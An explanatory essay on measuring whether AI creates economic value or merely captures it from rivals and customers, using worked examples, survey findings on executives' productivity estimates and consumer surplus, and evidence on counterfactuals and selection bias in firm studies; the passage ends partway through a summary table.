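# How to tell whether AI has created economic value or only captured it

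## What it means to create value and what it means to capture it

The value an activity creates is the net gain to everyone it affects, including customers, rivals, workers and third parties, after the cost of the resources it uses. The value captured is the gain to the firm or person doing it, whatever its source. A farmer who gets more wheat out of the same field both creates and captures value, but one who wins a strip of a neighbour's field in court only captures it, because the country has no more wheat than before.

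Claims about AI often confuse creating value with capturing it. Salesforce's *AI and Agents Propel Cyber Week to Record $336.6B in Global Spend* (2025), a press release from a company that sells AI tools to retailers, credits AI with having "driven" $67 billion of sales in the seven days up to Cyber Monday. It also says that AI "influenced" 20% of orders, which is a much weaker claim. Since $67 billion is almost exactly 20% of the week's sales, the figure seems to count every sale that AI influenced. Total sales grew by 7%, or about $22 billion, from the year before. Even if sales would not have grown at all without AI, shoppers would still have spent about $45 billion of that $67 billion somewhere. Average selling prices rose 6% and the number of orders only 2%, so most of the growth came from more expensive purchases.

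*The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026), an article on the marketing trade site Agile Brand Guide, reports that brands with AI shopping agents grew their sales 69% faster than traditional retailers in the 2026 season. The same site's *From Finding Deals to Filling Carts* (2026) cites figures from Constructor, a vendor, showing that shoppers who used a retailer's AI agent were three times as likely to buy and placed orders that were 13% larger. These figures may be accurate, but someone who asks an agent which boots are waterproof probably came to buy boots, and the brands that grew faster may have taken sales from the others.

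### A shop with a recommendation tool

Suppose a shop installs an AI tool that recommends products, and its revenue for the month rises by $100. Of this, $50 comes from people who would otherwise have bought from rival shops. Another $20 comes from purchases that existing customers would have made from the shop later, and $10 comes from higher prices on unchanged goods. Only the remaining $20 comes from purchases that would not otherwise have happened.

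Production costs at this shop and its rivals are 60% of sales at the old prices, and the tool costs $6. Buyers would have paid up to $25 for the new purchases, which cost them $20. The customers who switched shops gained $4 in value because they found things that suited them better.

Start with the shop's profit. The sales won from rivals leave $20 after costs. The price rise leaves its full $10, because the goods cost no more to produce than before. The new purchases leave $8. The purchases that customers brought forward add $8 now and take away $8 later, when those customers don't come back for what they already own. Subtract $6 for the tool, and profit is up by $32. (The month's accounts would show $40, because the $8 has yet to disappear.)

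The rivals lose $50 of sales but save $30 of costs, so they are $20 worse off. Customers lose $10 to the higher prices, gain $4 from the better match and gain $5 on the new purchases.

| Source | Revenue | Shop | Rivals | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales won from rivals | $50 | +20 | −20 | +4 | +4 |
| Purchases brought forward | $20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher prices | $10 | +10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
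| New purchases | $20 | +8 | 0 | +5 | +13 |
| Cost of the tool | | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | $100 | +32 | −20 | −1 | +11 |

The shop has captured $32, and the tool has created $11.

That $11 depends on assumptions that someone studying a real shop would have to check. One is that supplying the tool costs the vendor the full $6 fee. If it costs only $2, the other $4 is the vendor's profit, and the total gain is $15. Another is that the $20 of new spending takes no profit from other sellers. If buyers skipped a restaurant meal to afford it, the restaurant's lost profit belongs in the table too.

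### The general identity

The table's bottom row is a case of a general identity:

Value created = change for the adopting firm + change for its rivals + change for customers + change for workers + change for third parties

Each term compares what happens with AI to what would have happened without it. Third parties are everyone else, such as the AI vendor, taxpayers or the people who live next to a data centre.

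This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which long predates AI. Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011), in *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects*, explain it with a cement plant on the edge of a town. The owners look only at their own profit, while an economic analysis starts with that profit and adds everyone else's gains and losses. If the plant pays more than the going wage, the excess is a benefit to its workers. Its income tax is a cost to the owners and a benefit to the government. Its emissions harm the health of people in one neighbourhood. The plant is worth building if all these gains and losses add up to more than zero, even though some people lose. An analysis of AI treats wages in the same way. If someone loses a job to the tool and moves straight to one that pays $300 a month less, the analysis counts a loss of $300 a month rather than the whole salary.

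This sum counts every dollar equally, whoever gets it, and people object to that choice. Jenkins and colleagues defend it on the ground that a net gain would allow the winners to compensate the losers, though nothing obliges the winners to do so. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for judging spending proposals, offers an alternative that weights each group's gains and losses by income. To find a group's weight, analysts divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power 1.3. Suppose that the shop's customers have half the national median income, and that the owners of all the shops have twice the median. The customers' net loss of $1 then counts as about $2.46, the owners' combined gain of $12 counts as about $4.87, and the net gain falls from $11 to roughly $2.40. The manual tells analysts to present the weighted figure beside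 the unweighted one, which seems sensible, since the weighted figure mixes a judgement about fairness into a measurement of size.

The total also depends on whose gains and losses the analyst counts. The UK government normally counts only those of UK residents. If all the shop's rivals were abroad, this rule would exclude their $20 loss, and the total would be $31.

### The basic terms

The United Nations' *Production account*, a chapter of the 2025 edition of the international rulebook for national accounts, defines value added as the value of the goods and services a producer makes (its output) minus the value of those it uses up in making them. Statisticians add up value added rather than sales so that they don't count flour twice, once at the mill and again in the bread. In these accounts, a retailer produces the service of getting goods from one owner to another, not the goods themselves.

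Productivity is output relative to inputs. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, while total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs, chiefly labour and capital. Neither is the same as profit. Suppose the shop used to sell $1,000 of goods a month and spend $600 on all its inputs, and with the tool it sells $1,100 and spends $660. Profit is up, but each dollar of inputs brings in the same revenue as before. The ratio falls slightly after adjusting for the price rise, because higher prices raise revenue productivity (output measured in money) but not physical productivity (output measured in units of constant quality).

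A transfer is a gain to one party that another party loses. The $10 price rise is purely a transfer. The UK government uses the term more narrowly, for money that changes hands with nothing given in return, such as taxes, grants and fines, but it also concludes that a transfer in itself makes society neither richer nor poorer. A transfer can still make society richer or poorer through its effects. For example, a government loan may keep a business open. What the business then produces is a benefit, but the workers and premises it keeps are a cost, because other firms could have used them, perhaps more productively.

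The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same firm, worker or market without the AI. Every row of the table depends on it, but nobody observes it. A purchase that the AI only brought forward from next month looks the same in the sales records as one that would never have happened without it. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, found that Amazon's recommendations caused only about a quarter of the traffic that came through them. The rest came from people who would have reached the product anyway and found the link convenient. The study measured clicks on an older system, so its fraction is not a reliable estimate for the sales of a 2026 shopping agent, but it shows that a system can influence much more activity than it causes.

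To estimate a counterfactual, experimenters compare a treatment group, which gets the AI, with a control group, which doesn't. The shop could show recommendations to a random half of its customers and use the other half's spending to estimate what the first half would have spent there without them. That way, it wouldn't credit the AI with sales to people who came to buy boots anyway. But the shop couldn't tell from this experiment that half the extra money came from rivals. Using the rivals as the control group would be worse, because their $50 loss would raise the apparent effect from $100 to $150. This problem is called interference, and it occurs when treating one unit changes the outcome of another.

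Consumer surplus is the most users were willing to pay for something minus what they paid. On the shop's new purchases, it is $25 minus $20, or $5.

### Why new output and value created differ

In the shop example, the tool created $11 of value. Removing only the transfers would give the wrong answer, $20, which is the amount of new purchases. Producing those goods took $12 of resources and the tool took $6, and people could have put those resources to other uses, so the new purchases add a net $2. The other $9 is benefit to customers that doesn't appear in sales: $5 on the new purchases and $4 for the people who changed shops.

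That $4 is easy to overlook because the sales behind it are business stealing, meaning one firm's extra sales are taken from its rivals and none of them are new output. But a customer who moves to a better supplier still gains. The economy also gains when a customer moves to a supplier that uses fewer resources. If the shop could serve its $50 of switched sales for $20 where the rivals had needed $30, it would free $10 of labour and materials for other work, and the value created would be $21.

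Jenkins and colleagues derive the general rule by asking where a new plant's cement goes. The added supply lowers the price, so buyers use more cement and existing producers make less. The plant's output therefore divides into extra consumption and replaced production. The extra consumption is worth what buyers would pay for it, and the replaced production is worth the resources that the other producers no longer need. Suppose the plant sells 100 tonnes and the price falls from $10 to $9 a tonne, with 40 tonnes going to extra consumption and 60 replacing other producers' cement. With straight-line supply and demand curves, both parts are worth $9.50 a tonne on average, or $950 in all. The plant takes in $900, slightly less than the gross benefit, even though more than half its sales came from competitors. When a project is small enough that the price barely changes, its receipts nearly equal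 the gross benefit.

This is the best argument for taking a firm's revenue at face value, but it holds only in a market without distortions such as taxes, pollution or monopoly markups. In such a market, the last tonne a competitor makes costs as much as it sells for, so the competitor loses nothing by not making it. The rival shops, however, lose $50 of sales and free only $30 of resources. The $20 difference is what the AI-using shop earns on those sales. The higher the margins in an industry, the more a firm can gain by winning customers who were already well served.

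A new sale may be worth little to the buyer. Suppose the tool is very good at nudging, and buyers value the $20 of new purchases at only $11. The sales are still new, and the shop still makes its $8 on them, but the buyers lose $9, and the economy has spent $12 of resources on goods worth $11. This change alone takes the total in the table from plus $11 to minus $3, while the shop's profit is still up by $32.

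The opposite mistake is to see no gain because no money changed hands. Suppose someone repairs a dishwasher with the help of a free chatbot instead of paying a repairer $90. The job takes an hour that the owner values at $20, so the owner is $70 better off. The repairer loses $90 of revenue but saves $70 of time and parts, a loss of $20. The value created is the net gain of $50. Measured output falls by $90 until the repairer finds other work, because the United Nations rules exclude services that a household performs for itself, including repairs to its own appliances. Measured output can also miss gains in paid work. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reports an argument by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when it takes the form of better quality, saved time or outputs that markets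 price poorly.

Firms that raise productivity ahead of their competitors can widen their margins for a while, as McKinsey Quarterly points out. Once the competitors catch up, competition tends to pass the saving on to customers. A manager who looks only at profit may then conclude that the AI achieved nothing, even though it has made the whole industry's product cheaper.

### The questions to ask of a claim

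Anyone judging a claim that AI has created value needs to ask, in roughly this order:

1. Is the figure an amount of money, a quantity of goods or work, or a benefit to users?
2. What would have happened without the AI?
3. If the AI saved time, did the time turn into finished output that somebody wanted?
4. How much of the firm's gain did its rivals lose?
5. Are the users competing for a prize of fixed size, such as a job opening or the top place in a search result, so that their efforts cancel out once everyone has the same tool?
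6. Could the study behind the claim have detected displacement, meaning gains that come at the expense of non-users, later periods or other products?
7. How much remains across the whole economy once prices, rivals, workers and customers have all adjusted?

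## Choosing what to measure: revenue, quantity or benefit to users

A company that says AI made it 10% more productive may mean its staff bring in 10% more money or finish 10% more work. Neither figure would show whether customers get more out of the same amount of work. A study designed to test for one of these gains can give the wrong answer about the others.

### Splitting revenue into price and quantity

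Most studies of firms measure money, because that is what company accounts record. Revenue is price times quantity, so dividing by inputs gives:

Revenue ÷ inputs = price × (quantity ÷ inputs)

The left side is revenue productivity, and quantity divided by inputs is physical productivity. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log revenue productivity = log price + log physical productivity

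For small changes, a change in logs is about the same as a percentage change. If a firm's prices rise 2% and its physical productivity rises 3%, its revenue productivity rises about 5%.

For example, a translation agency might translate 1,000 documents a month at $100 each. After it starts using AI, its monthly revenue rises from $100,000 to $110,000 with the same staff and equipment, ignoring the cost of the AI. One possibility is that the AI identified which clients would accept a higher price, so the agency now charges an average of $110 for the same 1,000 documents. Log price has then risen by 0.095 (the log of 1.1), and physical productivity hasn't changed. Another possibility is that the staff now translate 1,100 documents at the old price of $100, so log physical productivity has risen by 0.095 and log price hasn't changed.

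In both cases, the agency's total revenue is the same and its revenue productivity rises by 0.095. But in the first case, clients pay an extra $10,000, which is a transfer to the agency. In the second, the agency produces 100 more translations from the same inputs, although a rival might otherwise have done some of them.

A gain can also leave revenue unchanged. Suppose the staff translate 1,100 documents, but every other agency has the same AI and competition pushes the price down to $90.91. Revenue is still $100,000, so revenue productivity hasn't changed. Physical productivity is up by 10%, and the clients get the whole benefit.

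Revenue can be a misleading measure of efficiency because efficient producers often charge less. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Producers with higher physical productivity tended to have lower prices, while those with higher revenue productivity tended to have higher prices. Earlier researchers had used revenue productivity to explain which producers survive, so they had mixed up efficiency with the ability to charge high prices.

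AI may lower some prices too. Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found in US industry accounts that industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. This is a correlation, but if AI is the cause, revenue understates AI's effect in those industries.

### Why this is harder for services

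To separate price from quantity, a researcher needs a unit that stays the same. A tonne of cement is much the same from one year to the next, but a translation may not be. If the agency's $110 translations contain fewer mistakes than the old ones, each might be worth 1.1 of the old ones to a client. The price per unit of constant quality then hasn't changed, and the whole 10% is a rise in physical productivity. If quality falls instead, and an agency turns out 1,100 translations each worth only 0.9 of an old one, it has produced the equivalent of 990 old ones. Someone has to judge how good the translations are, because the agency's accounts don't measure it.

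Markups cause a separate problem. A firm's markup is the gap between its price and the cost of supplying one more unit, and it can change for reasons unrelated to how well the firm works. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) has a model of legal services in which a premium firm serves two kinds of client. Some have matters on which nobody may use AI, and the others are flexible. If the premium firm doesn't use AI itself, its most profitable markup is one divided by the average price sensitivity of its clients.

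Suppose the firm loses 1% of its restricted work and 3% of its flexible work for each extra dollar on its hourly rate. If its work is split evenly between the two, the average loss is 2%, and the best markup is 1 ÷ 0.02, or $50 an hour. A rival then offers flexible clients a better AI service, and so many leave that flexible work makes up only a quarter of the premium firm's total. The average loss per extra dollar falls to 1.5%, and the best markup rises to about $67. The premium firm now does less work at a higher price, as the model predicts. Anyone measuring productivity by revenue per hour would record a gain, even though the firm hasn't adopted AI or improved anything.

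### What executives report and what revenue implies

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked the same firms about both output and revenue. They surveyed nearly 750 executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 603 came from The CFO Survey, a quarterly survey by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The median firm had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million, and 59% of firms had invested in AI in 2025.

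The executives estimated how much AI had changed their firm's output per worker, revenue, employment and capital over the past year, and how much it would change them over the next. They chose from bands, which the researchers converted to midpoints, so "1 to 5%" became 3%. The researchers counted "little to no change" as zero.

The answer about output per worker is the reported gain. The researchers then calculated a second figure, the implied gain:

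Implied gain in labour productivity = % change in revenue due to AI − % change in employment due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 3% and reduced its workforce by 3%, the implied gain in revenue per worker is about 6%. Both figures rest on the executives' own judgement of what AI did. The implied gain is stricter than a measure of output only because it excludes extra output that didn't bring in money.

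| Average effect of AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gain in output per worker | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied gain in revenue per worker | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Part of the implied gain not due to capital | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Weighting the firms to resemble the US economy barely changes the first two rows. At least three quarters of the firms had no implied gain in 2025, so the 0.6% average comes from a minority with gains of 3% or more.

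Finance had the largest implied gain in 2025, at about 0.8%. Manufacturing, construction and low-skill services such as retail and transport gained about 0.4%. For 2026, executives in finance and in high-skill services, such as health care and professional services, expected gains of more than 2%. Among firms that had invested in AI, the 2025 gains ranged from 0.8% to 1.5% by sector.

#### Where the implied gain comes from

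Workers can produce more because they have more equipment and software to work with, which economists call capital deepening. To separate this from everything else, Baslandze and colleagues used a standard formula:

Implied gain = capital's share × growth in capital per worker + residual

They set capital's share at 0.4 in manufacturing and construction, 0.3 in finance and high-skill services, and 0.2 in low-skill services. If AI raises a bank's capital per worker by 1% and its revenue per worker by 2%, the extra capital explains 0.3 percentage points of the revenue increase, and the residual is 1.7 points.

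Capital deepening explained about 15% of the gain on average, compared with roughly half in the computer boom of the 1990s. One reason for the difference is that most firms rent AI through subscriptions, which accountants treat as a running cost rather than capital. When the researchers estimated AI capital from what firms spent on hardware and in-house development, the share was 16% for 2025 and 24% for 2026.

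The residual is called revenue-based TFP. Some of it probably reflects efficiency, but Baslandze and colleagues point out that it also includes changes in product quality, in markups and in the use of bought-in goods and services. The translation agency that raised its prices by 10% and did nothing else would show revenue-based TFP growth of 10%.

Subscriptions can inflate the residual as well. Suppose that a firm with 100 employees replaces two of them with AI services that cost as much as their pay. Its revenue hasn't changed, so revenue per worker rises by 2%, and most of that 2% ends up in the residual. The firm is spending as much as before to produce as much as before. (Baslandze and colleagues put this the other way round in a footnote, where revenue-based TFP understates the gain if spending on bought-in inputs rises. But that spending has to come off revenue before anything counts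 as value added.)

The firms' reasons for investing in AI hint at what the residual contains. Among firms that had invested, those that put a high priority on developing or improving products had implied gains 0.8 points higher in 2025 than those that didn't, and expected gains 1.2 points higher in 2026. The differences were 0.8 and 1.1 points for firms that put a high priority on reaching or serving customers more effectively. Firms that put a high priority on production efficiency reported gains in output per worker 1.1 points higher in 2025, but their implied gains were no higher that year.

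Baslandze and colleagues conclude that the revenue gains come largely through innovation and demand. The demand result is weaker, because it fades when larger firms get more weight. Both results are also correlations with what firms hoped to achieve, which may differ from what they achieved. Innovation that improves a product usually benefits the people who buy it, whereas better marketing may mostly move them from one seller to another.

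#### Why the two figures differ

Executives reported a productivity gain three times as large as the one implied by their own answers about revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is that gains take time to reach revenue, along with quality improvements that haven't yet raised it. In the Richmond Fed podcast *What CFOs Say About AI Adoption* (2026), co-author John Graham describes a firm that trains its staff in the first half of a year, produces more in the second half and sells the extra output the following year. Baslandze and colleagues also suggest that executives count smoother workflows and a more capable organisation as productivity.

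The reported gain for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain for 2026 in all four sectors, which would fit a lag of one year. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, and if they were too optimistic about 2025, they may be too optimistic about 2026 as well. Interviewed for *CFOs believe AI is paying off. Researchers aren’t so sure—yet* (Estrada, 2026), Graham accepts that optimism is possible but puts more weight on timing. The executives do have a good record of forecasting their firms' overall sales growth, although that is easier to know than how much of the growth AI caused.

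The identity at the start of this section suggests another explanation. If the executives were right about output per worker and the implied figure for revenue per worker is also right, AI must have lowered prices by the difference, about 1.2% in 2025. Customers would then have received two thirds of the gain. The survey covered AI's effects on revenue and several kinds of cost, but not on selling prices, so it can't test this. Graham told Estrada that companies that expanded their AI investment late in 2025 hadn't yet adjusted their pricing, so price cuts on this scale seem unlikely. Delay and optimism are more plausible explanations, but the survey can't distinguish between them either.

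Company accounts don't settle whether AI has created value or only captured it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares revenue per employee at large US companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that it wasn't consistently higher at companies that had adopted AI more deeply. One possible reason is that, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive employees are keener to adopt AI. Revenue per employee also depends heavily on the type of business, so an oil refiner will have a far higher figure than a restaurant chain, whatever either does with AI.

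### Benefits that never become revenue

These measures all start with a firm that sells something, so they leave out the benefit to a person who uses a free chatbot to understand a lease or plan a week of meals. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to put a dollar value on such uses by asking people how much they would have to be paid to stop.

They surveyed 1,491 US users of generative AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person saw one sum of money, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and said whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT and Gemini for a month in exchange for it. Because different people saw different sums, the answers show how the share who refuse falls as the offer rises. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these shares:

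Probability of accepting = Λ(α + β × log of the offer)

Λ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α and β are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The median is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals up to $500, so it counts anyone who wants more than $500 as wanting exactly $500.

To get a national total, the researchers multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months.

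| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean compensation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion comes from higher valuations, $19 billion from new users, and the rest from the two together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?* updates these estimates and puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, so the latest growth came from additional users.

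Sellers receive far less than this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a similar comparison that two of them made for 2024, with about $97 billion of consumer surplus against $7 billion of US revenue. If these figures are roughly right, judging AI by its sellers' revenue misses most of the benefit to users.

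### How far to trust the $172 billion

Consumer surplus is normally based on willingness to pay for something. The survey instead measured what people would accept to give it up, which is usually more than they would pay to get it. Income also limits what people can pay. A student with $30 to spare can't pay $200 for a month of AI, but can sincerely refuse $200 to go without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose willingness to accept because users already have these tools and would be losing them. That is reasonable for measuring how much worse off people would be without AI, but it doesn't show what a company could charge. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that someone who gives up a tool also stops paying for it, so the subscription price doesn't need to be subtracted from the answer.

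A bigger concern is that the question was hypothetical. Nobody had to give up their accounts, and anyone who refused $500 lost no real money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the bias is probably similar in each survey, which would make the estimated growth more reliable than the estimated level.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using real money. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each of four AI assistants. One assistant was then picked at random, and participants who had bid at least the cost of providing it could use it for that price, while the others got nothing. Since the bid decides whether people buy but not what they pay, they have no reason to give a false figure. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants design computer games with an AI coding agent, and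 other participants can pay up to $1 to play one of these instead of a basic game. This measures how much more players value the new game than the basic one, which is closer to the value AI creates than the full value of playing a game would be. The designers also state what they would pay to keep the job, which measures their own benefit. But both experiments concern small, specific purchases, and neither can measure the value of a whole technology.

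#### The mean and the median

The mean in March 2026 was about 11 times the median, because a small group of people said they value AI very highly. About 12% refused even $500. If each of them counts as $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean. The fitted curve depends on this group even more, since the published mean and median imply a curve on which about 18% of users would refuse $500 and contribute roughly $88. If every user valued AI as much as the median user, the total would be about $16 billion a year.

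A total should include the enormous benefits that a few people may get, so the median isn't the right basis for it. The $500 cap could also make the estimate too low, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. But most of the $172 billion depends on the answers that are hardest to believe without real money at stake. The respondents also came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. If they use AI more often than the average user does, multiplying their valuations by 115 million users gives too high a total, because regular users had a median valuation $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users. But the count of users leaves out everyone over 64, which lowers the total.

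#### When everyone loses access

Each person in the survey imagined losing AI while everyone else kept it. Adding up their answers doesn't give the loss if everyone lost AI, because people would have different substitutes. Someone who loses access alone can ask a friend with a chatbot to look something up. If everyone lost access, that option would disappear, but online forums would become busier and more tutors and editors would offer their services. Those services might also become more expensive, which would hurt existing customers. The true total could be larger or smaller than the sum of the answers.

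The amount people would want in return for giving up AI also depends on how long they would go without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people might want more than 12 times as much for a year as for a month. But a year would also give them more time to find alternatives, which could lower the figure.

The survey question also covers all AI tools at once, so it measures the value of the whole category. Any one product could be worth far less, because a user who would want $100 to give up all AI tools might want almost nothing to give up ChatGPT and keep Gemini.

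#### Private benefits that cost someone else

People may value AI because it helps them beat someone else. Suppose two salespeople compete for a monthly bonus of $300, both use AI, and each wins half the time. Each can then expect $150 a month. If one gave up AI, the other would always win, so each would want $150 a month to stop using it. By the survey's method, their consumer surplus would total $300 a month. But if both stopped, each would still win half the time, so neither would be worse off.

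Nobody knows how much of the $172 billion is like this. Almost half of the people in the survey used AI for work, and they valued it more than otherwise similar users did. Much of that work is surely useful to customers and employers, but adding the $172 billion to estimates of business productivity would then count some of the same value twice. For example, if AI helps a freelancer earn an extra $100 a month, the freelancer may demand $100 to give it up, and the same $100 also appears in business revenue.

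Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate leaves out producers' gains and wider effects, such as lost expertise or faster scientific discovery, so it isn't a full account of welfare. The estimate is good evidence that the benefit to users is much larger than the sellers' revenue suggests, but the exact amount is very uncertain.

Which measure to use depends on who is asking. A firm deciding whether to renew an AI contract mainly needs to know how AI affects its revenue and costs. A government deciding whether AI has made the economy more productive needs to know the quantity of output, adjusted for changes in quality, and the benefits that people don't pay for.

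| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per worker | Money from sales for each employee | Lower prices, free services and better quality at the same price | Price rises, sales taken from rivals and work moved to suppliers |
| Revenue-based TFP | Revenue growth that labour and capital don't explain | The same benefits as revenue per worker | Higher markups, sales taken from rivals and output that depends on bought-in AI services |
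| Physical productivity | Goods or finished work for each unit of input | Better quality, unless the researcher adjusts for it | Worse work counted as equal to the old, and output of little use to anyone |
| Executives' estimates of output per worker | Improvements that managers notice, including some not yet sold | Benefits to customers that managers don't see | Optimism, and improvements that never lead to more output |
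| Willingness to pay, with real money | What users would give up to get the product | Needs of people who can't afford to pay, and benefits to non-users | Advantages gained at someone else's expense |
| Willingness to accept, from a survey | What users say they would need in order to go without | Valuations above the cap, and benefits to non-users | Exaggerated answers, advantages gained at someone else's expense, and earnings that business revenue already includes |

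## Working out what would have happened without AI

Any measure an analyst chooses only describes a firm that used AI. To find out how much of the result AI caused, the analyst also has to estimate what would have happened without it. Companies often skip this step and credit a tool with every sale it was involved in. Experiments at eBay, the online marketplace, showed how misleading that can be.

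### The eBay experiments

eBay used to pay search engines to show its ads alongside the ordinary results. Many people clicked on the ads and then bought something, so the ads looked very profitable. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested this by switching the ads off.

The researchers first tested ads on brand keywords, meaning searches that include the word "eBay". In March 2012, eBay stopped paying for these ads on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines but kept them on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free links on the same page. Someone who searches for "eBay shoes" is already trying to reach eBay, so the company had been paying for visits it would have had anyway. The researchers found no measurable short-term benefit from these ads.

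Someone who searches for "used guitar" may not have eBay in mind, so ads on non-brand keywords had a better chance of working. eBay switched these ads off on Google for about two months in about 30% of US market regions, chosen at random, and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The ads raised sales by an estimated 0.7%, too little to distinguish from zero. Their estimated return was −63%, so each dollar spent brought in about 37 cents. The ads did lead new and infrequent customers to buy more, but most of the money went on regular customers, who would have bought anyway.

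A standard statistical analysis of eBay's sales and ad spending gave a return of more than 4,100%. Adjusting for differences between regions and dates still left it at about 1,600%. Both estimates were too high because people search more when they are about to buy, and more searches mean more clicks for eBay to pay for. Ad spending and sales therefore rise together even if the ads have no effect.

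eBay was already one of the best-known sellers on the internet, so a little-known shop might get much more from the same ads. But a retailer's AI shopping assistant can take credit for existing demand in the same way.

### Why AI users differ from other firms

Most evidence on AI comes from comparing firms that chose to use it with firms that didn't, and the two groups differ in other ways. Better firms tend to adopt first. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. In the UK, larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI.

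*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found a similar gap in growth among 21,559 US firms. The median firm that went on to buy AI grew its headcount by 6.0% in the year before, compared with 1.6% for the median firm that never bought it. The data come from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software and employs two of the authors, and from Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company that employs the third.

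The choice of comparison group can determine whether AI appears to have had an effect. Kharazian and colleagues found that firms that spent little on AI had 6.5% more employees after adopting it than would be expected from firms that never adopted it. When they used firms that adopted AI later as the comparison, the difference was −0.6%, which is not statistically different from zero. The 6.5% difference came entirely from comparing growing firms with stagnant ones.

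Businesses also tend to adopt AI alongside other investments. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines US factories that used AI in 2021 for jobs such as inspecting products and predicting when machines would need maintenance. Factories that used more AI had higher value added, but the difference was no longer statistically significant among factories of similar size in the same industry. It turned negative once the researchers also accounted for management practices and the amount of machinery. A factory one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) had 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP). Without data on machinery, the researchers would have credited AI with some of what the machines produced.

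How much of a saving is due to AI sometimes depends on what the firm would have done without it. Suppose a warehouse could save $20,000 a year by reorganising its shelves, nothing by installing AI alone, and $60,000 by doing both. If it would have reorganised anyway, AI adds $40,000. If it reorganised only because of the AI, both the full $60,000 and the cost of reorganising are due to AI.

Firms may also buy AI just when they are about to grow. A start-up that has raised money might hire ten people and sign up for AI tools in the same month. In Ramp's data, 34% of the firms that bought AI had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of those that didn't. Comparing each firm with its own past removes permanent differences, such as a good location, but not this one, because the growth and the AI use start at the same time. The bias can also make AI's effect look too small, if firms in trouble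 turn to AI to cut costs.

Datasets also differ on which firms count as AI users. In late 2025, a US Census Bureau survey put the share of firms using AI at about 18%, while the US executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey put it at 78%. McElheran and colleagues got 23% from a factory survey when they counted both uses of AI and specific technologies, but 13% when they counted only the technologies. Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that such datasets can lead to different conclusions because they measure different things, such as inventing AI and using it.

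Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured AI use mainly by counting employees with AI skills. Kharazian and colleagues counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, which leaves out firms whose staff use free chatbots. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, counted listed companies as users if they described their own use of AI on calls with investors in two consecutive quarters, but a company can easily use AI without mentioning it. If AI raises output by 4% and half of the supposed non-users have it too, comparing them with users will show a gain of only 2%.

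Failed adopters cause the opposite problem, because they often drop out of the data. For example, suppose 100 firms adopt AI and 100 similar firms don't. Ten of the adopters close and the other 90 grow by 5%, while five of the non-adopters close and the other 95 grow by 4%. The surviving adopters grew one percentage point faster than the surviving non-adopters. But when closed firms are included, the adopters' total output fell by 5.5% and the non-adopters' by 1.2%.

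Ramp's data include a firm only in months when it spends at least $5,000 through Ramp and has at least five employees. Firms that collapse therefore drop out of the average, whether or not they had adopted AI. The direction of the resulting error depends on whether adopters or non-adopters fail more often.

### What the firm-level studies found

| Study | Estimate | Compared with | What has to be true |
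|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | 19.5% more sales from 2010 to 2018 for one standard deviation more AI investment | Other US public firms, after adjusting for industry and starting conditions | The firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate |
| McElheran and colleagues, adjusted comparison | 1.33% lower TFP for one standard deviation more AI use | Similar factories that used less AI | The adjustments cover everything else that matters |
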